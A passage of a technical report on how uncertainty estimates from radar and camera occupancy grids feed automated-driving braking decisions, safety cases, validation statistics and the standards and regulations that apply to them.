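The threshold for braking depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is. If hitting an object is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, braking is better when 1,000*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/1,001 (about 0.001). Five repeated outputs of 0.2 lower the accumulated probability to 0.00098, just below this threshold, so the vehicle would release the brakes after the fifth repetition of the error.

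A network therefore has to be accurate at very small probabilities. Confusing 0.0005 with 0.005 hardly affects the average calibration error, but it changes the decision. Such small values are also hard to check, because to measure a frequency of 0.001 to within about 30%, engineers need around ten occurrences, and so about 10,000 independent situations.

The threshold also applies to the whole area the car is about to cross, and a probability for that area is hard to derive from the cells because the result depends on their size. *Lambda-Field* (Laconte, Debain and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which every cell on a path has a 0.1 probability of being occupied. If the path crosses four small cells, the probability of at least one obstacle is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. If two larger cells cover the same ground, it is 0.19.

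This calculation also treats the cells as independent, although an object usually fills several of them. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) calls the assumption clearly incorrect, but notes that a laser's many precise measurements quickly outweigh it. Radar measurements are fewer and noisier. *Automatic Mapping of the Indoor World with Personal Radars* (2019) calls the assumption quite inaccurate for radar because the antenna also picks up echoes from outside its main direction. *Object-Oriented Grid Mapping in Dynamic Environments* (2023) instead uses a measurement of one part of an object to update the object's other cells.

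If the dependence between cells is unknown, a planner can only calculate bounds on the probability that at least one is occupied. For ten cells that each have a 0.01 probability of being occupied, the bounds are 0.01, if the cells are always occupied together, and 0.10, if no two are ever occupied at the same time.

Laconte and colleagues avoid the dependence on cell size by storing a density λ, the expected number of collisions per square metre. The probability of a collision on a path is 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ is the sum of λ times area along the path. Splitting a cell in two leaves Λ unchanged. They also multiply the probability by the momentum the vehicle would lose, so driving more slowly reduces the risk even if the map is unchanged. *SAFARI* (2026) uses the same kind of map for robot inspection. However, the method still treats separate areas as independent and estimates λ from how often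 beams hit something in a cell or pass through it. Lidar provides both counts, but radar gives little direct evidence that a cell is empty.

### The probability of an undetected object

Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, propose that the planner should receive two things: a list of detected objects and, for each relevant stretch of road, the probability that it contains an object missing from the list. They calculate this probability from a grid of 50 cm cells produced by a camera network trained on pedestrians:

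1. They choose an area, in their test 10 by 20 m in front of the car, and remove the cells that belong to detected pedestrians.
2. They add up the remaining probabilities. For small probabilities, the sum is close to the result for independent cells.
3. They divide by 5, because a typical pedestrian fills five cells, and limit the result to 1.
4. They correct it using recorded scenes in which they know whether the area contained a pedestrian.

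The area has 800 cells. If each has a probability of 0.0001, every cell is well below the braking threshold, but the probabilities sum to 0.08 and the estimate for the area is 0.016, which is 16 times the threshold. A planner that checks cells one by one would miss this.

Correcting the cells individually reduced their calibration error from 0.00035 to 0.000013, but the error for the whole area rose from 0.011 to 0.069. Directly correcting the area's probability reduced the area's error to 0.003. The area's probability depends on how the cells vary together, which correcting them individually does not account for.

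An error of 0.003 is small, but it is three times the braking threshold. The test also contained only 30 undetected pedestrians in 4,096 frames. A constant estimate of 0.007 would be almost perfectly calibrated on this data but would not help the car at all. Kängsepp and Kull sorted the frames into ten equal groups of about 410, with an average of three undetected pedestrians in each. That is too few frames per group to confirm a probability of 0.001. They call for more data, consider the network's estimates too high for safe driving, and leave unfamiliar objects to future work.

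Nobody has yet shown that the method works with radar. The calculation would be the same, but a pedestrian who returns no echo may have no effect on the cell probabilities. The correction in step 4 would then have to account for such pedestrians, and it could do so only if the recordings included them.

### Choosing a speed

When the segmentation is uncertain, the vehicle should often slow down rather than brake fully. A car that reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs *v*/2 + *v*²/12 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second.

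| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 12.5 m | 52.1 m | 65 m |
| 19 m/s (68 km/h) | 9.5 m | 30.1 m | 40 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 7.5 m | 18.8 m | 26 m |

A car travelling at 25 m/s cannot stop before an uncertain patch 40 m ahead. Even with full braking, it would reach the patch at about 17 m/s. At 15 m/s, the car could continue for another 14 m, scan the patch again and still stop in time. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it can stop within 40 m only if it is travelling at about 14 m/s or less.

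An early warning lets the car brake more gently. If the car detects the patch at 100 m, braking at less than 3 m/s² is enough to slow it from 25 to 19 m/s by the time the patch is 40 m away. The range at which the uncertainty estimate works is therefore as important as its accuracy.

The planner can also change the path. *UAP-BEV* (2023) describes a planner for camera-based grids that learns how far the predicted distances to obstacles differ from the true ones. It then compares many paths and prefers the one most likely to avoid a collision. Uncertainty grows as the network predicts further ahead in time, so a path that looks safe now needs frequent checking.

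### Matching the response to the cause

The same total uncertainty can require different responses depending on where it comes from.

| Situation | Typical sign | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous return | Similar shares for free and occupied | Slow down and look again from a new position |
| Hidden area | High share for "unknown" | Drive slowly enough to stop before it |
| Unfamiliar object | Networks disagree, or the features are unusual | Treat it as an obstacle and check with another sensor |
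| Conflicting sensors | Strong evidence for both free and occupied | Slow down and rely on the sensor better suited to the conditions |
| Unfamiliar conditions | High uncertainty across the whole grid | Slow down, then hand over or stop |

Repeating a radar measurement helps only if the new measurement can differ from the old one. A car that waits in front of an object with an ambiguous return may keep receiving the same echo, whereas moving two metres changes the viewing angle. Another sensor helps only if it works in the current conditions. In fog, for example, a camera may be unable to identify what caused the radar return.

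Handing control to a human takes too long when an object is nearby. At 25 m/s, a car reaches an object 40 m away in 1.6 seconds, but it travels 125 m in the 5 seconds a driver might need to take over. Handing over suits problems that develop gradually, such as worsening weather, and the car must keep driving safely until the driver responds. A vehicle without a driver has to find a place to stop, and stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than continuing slowly to the next exit.

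In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) propose several uncertainty thresholds for a camera network. As the uncertainty rises, the system first issues a notification, then slows the vehicle and finally brings it into a safe state. They estimate uncertainty with dropout. To save computation, one version runs the network once on each of several successive frames instead of several times on the same frame. The movement between frames adds some uncertainty, which limits how many frames this version can use.

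In a simple test with handwritten digits, rotating the images by up to 90 degrees reduced the network's accuracy by more than 90% but its confidence by only 14%. The dropout uncertainty followed the errors more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, about nine points higher than for confidence.

The thresholds apply to the average uncertainty of the whole image. This works for detecting night or snow, but not a small obstacle. If 12 of 40,000 cells have an uncertainty of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.0003. A vehicle therefore needs a separate threshold for the cells along its path.

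### The cost of false alarms

Caution can also cause accidents. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 25 m apart, and the driver of the rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² and the rear car then brakes equally hard, the rear car needs a gap of 37.5 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car. If the front car slows at only 2 m/s², the rear car can stop in time by braking harder. The rear-end collisions reported in the Hyundai recall show that this risk is real.

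The harm from needless braking therefore depends on the traffic. With a truck close behind, a collision ahead might be only 100 times as harmful as needless braking, which raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. A planner that uses a fixed threshold would brake too readily in dense traffic or too late on an empty road. Slowing gently is less harmful than braking hard, so it is justified at a lower probability, and it gives the car time to resolve the uncertainty.

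At ten frames per second, a system that raises a false alarm in only 0.01% of frames still raises 3.6 an hour. Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames would almost eliminate them if the errors were independent, but a ghost that appears in one frame is likely to appear in the next two. Waiting for the extra frames also delays the response to a real object by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 25 m/s travels 5 m.

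## What does a safety case need from the uncertainty estimate?

A carmaker that sets a braking threshold also has to show that the threshold is safe. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An uncertainty estimate belongs in a safety case only if it supports a specific claim and engineers have tested it for that purpose.

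### A small safety argument

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car stops before a stationary obstacle". Evidence is often statistical, but Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, also accept well-documented design processes. The argument explains why the evidence makes the claim believable. No sound argument connects an mIoU of 0.9994 to the claim that a car stops for obstacles, because a network can reach that score and still miss every post in its lane.

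For a car that brakes automatically in town, using a radar grid, part of the safety case could look like this:

- The car stops before any stationary obstacle at least 30 cm wide in its path, at up to 50 km/h on dry urban roads.
  - The software correctly calculates which cells the car would cross while braking.
  - Cells reported free in the braking path are free.
    - In the permitted conditions, noise and ambiguity rarely make the network report an occupied cell as free.
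    - The system notices unfamiliar objects and conditions, and stops reporting the affected cells as free.
    - The system does not report hidden cells as free.
    - The probabilities that the planner compares with its thresholds match observed frequencies.
  - The car brakes in time whenever a cell in the braking path is not reported free.

The four innermost claims should together cover every way a cell reported as free can be occupied, but they leave out objects that the lidar missed when it produced the training and test labels. The evidence therefore has to include obstacles whose positions engineers measured by hand.

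"Cells reported free are free" is still too vague to test. Sicking and colleagues turn each quantitative requirement into an acceptance criterion with three parts: the data it applies to, a measure of quality and a threshold. One for this claim might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Encounters with a stationary obstacle at least 30 cm wide in the braking path, at 50 km/h on dry urban roads, by day and night |
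| Measure | Share of encounters in which the system still reports all the obstacle's cells as free when the car is 30 m away |
| Threshold | At most 0.1%, shown with 95% confidence |

The car needs those 30 m to stop. It needs 46 m on a slippery road, so slippery roads require a separate criterion. Another criterion must limit false alarms.

The threshold depends on the collision rate the company accepts for the whole car. Suppose a car meets such an obstacle once every 10,000 km, and the company accepts one collision from this cause per 10 million km. Then at most one encounter in 1,000 can end in a collision. If the camera detects 90% of the obstacles that the radar misses, the radar can miss up to 1% of them overall. If the camera detects only half of those missed obstacles, the radar's limit falls to 0.2%. Sicking and colleagues call this step inevitably qualitative because it relies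 on assumptions, such as the 10,000 km and the 90% used here.

They also warn that a system can satisfy a criterion without achieving the criterion's purpose. If all the test obstacles are metal, a network could pass and still miss plastic crates. They recommend that several experts write criteria for the same requirement independently, so that one person's blind spot matters less.

### Which claim does each estimate support?

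Each kind of uncertainty supports a different claim and needs its own evidence. Every decision based on a numerical uncertainty estimate also depends on calibration, though calibration is not a separate kind of uncertainty.

| Estimate | Claim it supports | Evidence | Likeliest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and ambiguity | The network works well enough in the permitted conditions | Miss rates for each condition and type of obstacle | A good average hides one bad condition |
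| Unfamiliarity | The system notices when it leaves those conditions | Alarm rates for objects and weather kept out of training | The test contains only objects that somebody thought of |
| Hidden cells | The system does not treat unseen cells as free | Obstacles placed behind parked vehicles and followed over many frames | Test labels exclude hidden cells |
| Calibration | Each numerical threshold has its intended effect | Observed frequencies near the threshold, in the accumulated map | Too few rare events to measure the frequency |

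The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is permitted to operate, such as "motorways by day, without snow". Within it, an estimate of noise can warn the planner about ambiguous returns. Sicking and colleagues distinguish between passive estimates, which are used only to collect data for later improvements, and active ones, which change what the vehicle does. A passive estimate can be useful if it is right on average, but an active one has to be right in individual critical situations, so they suggest calculating the calibration error separately for safety-critical scenes. One of their examples of a task-specific requirement, that uncertainty should be high in areas containing undetected objects, applies directly to a radar grid.

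**Unfamiliarity.** An ODD is a description in words, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can specify it down to the level of sensor data. A car on a dry motorway by day is within the ODD above even if a mattress lies in its lane. Ordinary software can check some written conditions, for example by comparing the car's position with a map, but the epistemic estimate has to cover what the description leaves out, such as the mattress.

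The uncertainty estimate has to work in conditions where the network does not. If a carmaker approves the network for rain of up to 5 mm per hour, the estimate still has to be reliable at 20 mm per hour, or it cannot warn that the rain is too heavy for the network. Sicking and colleagues therefore give the estimate a wider operational design domain (ODD) than the network. Engineers then have to test the estimate in conditions where the car is not allowed to drive itself.

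This is the weakest of the four claims. Abrecht and colleagues note that an uncertainty computed by a network has the same generalisation problems as the network's other outputs, and that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. The poor detection rates for motorcycles and road debris in camera and lidar tests are consistent with this.

The claim about hidden cells can rest partly on a fixed rule instead of a learned estimate. For example, the software could keep every cell behind the first strong return "unknown" unless the radar has received an echo from beyond it. Engineers can check such a rule by inspecting the code, which is not possible with a network's weights. However, the car would treat more of the road as unknown and slow down more often. The software also has to preserve the rule's effect when it combines frames, which can turn a mostly unknown cell into a free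 one within a second.

An uncertainty estimate that is compared with a threshold must also be stable over time. Abrecht and colleagues describe networks whose confidence in an object changes considerably between nearly identical frames. If the estimated probability of an obstacle keeps crossing the braking threshold, the car may repeatedly brake and release. Tests should therefore measure how long a warning lasts as well as whether it occurs.

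Uncertainty estimation is only one of 14 safety concerns in Abrecht and colleagues' catalogue, which groups them by source: the open world, the data, the network itself and its evaluation. For each concern, engineers can trace a chain from cause to harm. In the case of the posts, the training data contained too few thin objects, which left the network weak at recognising them. When a row of posts stands in the lane, the network labels the cells free and the car fails to brake. If the network instead labels the posts as a wall, the error causes no harm because the car still stops.

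The catalogue is a useful check on a safety case because the other concerns it lists can undermine the evidence for the uncertainty estimate. For example, if frames from one drive are in both the training and test data, the estimate will look better calibrated than it is.

### How many encounters are enough?

If a system fails in a share *p* of encounters, and encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is just under 0.05. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure, so such a result shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For other values of *n*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/*n*.

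| Independent encounters without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single failure in 3,000 encounters raises the limit to 0.16%. To meet the 0.1% threshold with one failure, the test would need about 4,740 encounters.

All frames from one encounter count as a single observation. A radar running at ten frames per second records 3,000 frames in five minutes, but if they show only 30 obstacles for ten seconds each, the limit is 9.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 separate observations would give. Abrecht and colleagues warn that encounters in the same part of a city can also be related.

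The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 encounters took place in rain, the limit on the failure rate in rain is 2%. A carmaker that needs a limit of 0.1% in rain as well has to collect 3,000 rainy encounters.

If a test fleet meets one obstacle per 10,000 km, it would have to drive 30 million km to meet 3,000. Engineers can avoid most of that driving by placing obstacles on a test track or simulating them, but they then choose which obstacles the network is tested on. Suppose 1% of the obstacles on real roads are of a kind that nobody included, and the network misses all of them. The true failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the limit, even if the network detected every obstacle in the test.

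Reusing a test also weakens it. If engineers see three failures, adjust the uncertainty threshold until the failures disappear and then report zero failures in 3,000 encounters, the calculation no longer holds. They need new encounters for the final test. After retraining, the network may fail where it used to work. Engineers can reuse the recordings to look for such failures, but they cannot assume that the old failure rate still applies.

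### What standards and laws require

No major standard or law for automated driving is known to require a perception network to output its uncertainty. Most of these standards and laws leave the technical solution to the manufacturer, who has to justify it.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Standard, 2018 edition | Risks from faults in electronics and software |
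| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022 edition | Risks from systems that work as built but not well enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024, due for revision | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Standard, first published in 2020 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Approval of automated driving systems |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026 | Common rules for automated driving systems |
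| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | In force, amended in 2026 | Approval of fully automated vehicles |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary, with an update in progress | Automated driving systems |

The industry standard ISO 26262 applies if a radar antenna fails, while ISO 21448 applies if the radar and software work as built but the network labels bollards as free space. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. An uncertainty estimate can help with this monitoring by selecting unusual scenes for engineers to examine, but it will miss scenes in which the network was confidently wrong.

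ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so it focuses on principles for a safety argument specific to each project. One clause covers safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and another covers the design of metrics and thresholds. The August 2024 draft covers confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification, alongside redundancy and methods for unfamiliar data, in an informative annex, which offers options but imposes no requirements. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned uncertainty monitor needs its own safety requirements and evidence. ISO now lists the document as due for revision, a status that the Serbian standards institute's entry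 for it dates to February 2026.

UL 4600 is a US standard that centres on the safety case and does not prescribe a particular technology. Sämann and colleagues found its 2020 draft useful as a collection of guidelines, but said it lacked a concise overview of why neural networks fail. Abrecht and colleagues' catalogue provides much of that overview.

**UN rules.** In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of one version, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the notification.

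The global technical regulation requires manufacturers to set up a safety management system, to test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, to document a safety case and to monitor vehicles after sale, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence, like the example above. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric. The rules are also technology-neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir observes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Requiring networks to output uncertainty would fit poorly with that approach.

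Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Britain reported in September that some requirements have no provision for assessing them. In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's internal processes instead of technical requirements, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. Chinese papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs in March cover measuring risk on the road and managing uncertainty from prediction to planning.

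Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single model performs the whole driving task, from sensor data to driving decisions. Such a system may not produce a grid, so the example argument's claim that "cells reported free are free" would not apply. The manufacturer would then have to make claims about the car's behaviour.

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in automated valet parking. A 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex) added technical specifications for valet parking. The regulation names missed and false detections among the hazards that manufacturers must control. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Manufacturers must state their acceptance criteria and show that the system meets them,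 but the required description of the safety concept has no entry for perception uncertainty.

The rule compares the whole vehicle with human drivers, so a calibration error of 1% is not enough to determine whether the vehicle meets it. The safety case has to connect that error to collisions, as the example does using the frequency of obstacles and the performance of the camera.

In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA opened a year-long public consultation in July 2026, and that the proposed topics include a chapter on safety cases. The federal emergency-braking standard will be binding, but it tests the car's behavior rather than the output of its neural networks.

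### Should safety depend on the uncertainty estimate?

Researchers and engineers disagree about how much of the safety argument should rest on uncertainty measured while driving. Some treat it as a central safeguard, while others rely on redundant sensors and tests of the whole vehicle and consider uncertainty a useful extra.

Rahman and colleagues argue for monitoring the network's reliability during driving, because tests before release cannot cover everything a vehicle will meet and there are no labels on the road to show when the network is wrong. Without such monitoring, they argue, the safety of the whole system is in question. A monitor can hand over to a simpler but safer system or trigger a stop. Abrecht and colleagues also consider reliable uncertainty estimates key to safety, although their catalogue lists the difficulties.

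The main objection is that the monitor is usually a learned component too. If the training data contain no plastic crates, the network and its uncertainty estimate may both fail when one appears. Redundancy avoids depending on a network's estimate of its own uncertainty. Sämann and colleagues list ensembles and the fusion of different sensors among the ways to make perception safer.

A monitor can improve safety without being perfect. If the network misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor catches 80% of those misses, the combined miss rate is 0.2%. But this calculation requires the monitor's detection rate on obstacles the network missed. A monitor may catch 80% of all unfamiliar objects but only 10% of the missed obstacles, because those tend to look familiar. It then reduces the miss rate only from 1% to 0.9%.

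Measuring the share of misses that the monitor catches takes many encounters. At a miss rate of 1%, a test with 3,000 encounters produces about 30 misses. If the monitor catches 24 of them, its true catch rate lies between about 61% and 92% with 95% confidence. A cautious safety case would use the lower figure, which gives a combined miss rate of 0.39%.

Redundancy has a similar weakness. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 2% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.04% of encounters. Now suppose all the misses occur in the hardest tenth of encounters, such as small plastic objects on a dark road, where each sensor independently misses 20%. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still 2%, but both miss the same obstacle in 0.4% of encounters, ten times as often. Engineers have to measure these joint failures because they can't be calculated from the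 separate miss rates. Even with redundant sensors, the software still needs some estimate of uncertainty to decide how much to trust each sensor when they disagree.

Whole-vehicle tests measure the outcome that matters, whether the car avoids a collision, and they also work for an end-to-end system without a grid. But passing them cannot show how the car will react to an object that was not in the test, which is the case engineers want a monitor for. Data from cars already on the road can help. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with safety indicators based on driving behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883 on a set of recordings with 1,402 crashes. Such indicators need no uncertainty estimate, but they often respond only when the situation is already dangerous.

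A monitor can also check whether the network's output contradicts data from another sensor, which makes it less dependent on the network's own confidence. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that finds the edges of the road from the geometry of neighbouring lidar points and compares them with a camera network's labels. A similar check for radar could flag every cell that the network labels free but where the lidar has returns from above the road surface. This would catch an unfamiliar object that the network confidently labels as free space, provided the lidar detects the object.

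For radar grids, the case against relying on learned uncertainty is currently stronger than the case for it, because nobody has shown that such an estimate catches most of the unfamiliar obstacles that a radar network misses. A carmaker can still use the estimate to slow the car early or select recordings for training. If it also counts the estimate towards the 0.1% limit, it should count only the share of missed obstacles that the estimate has been shown to catch.
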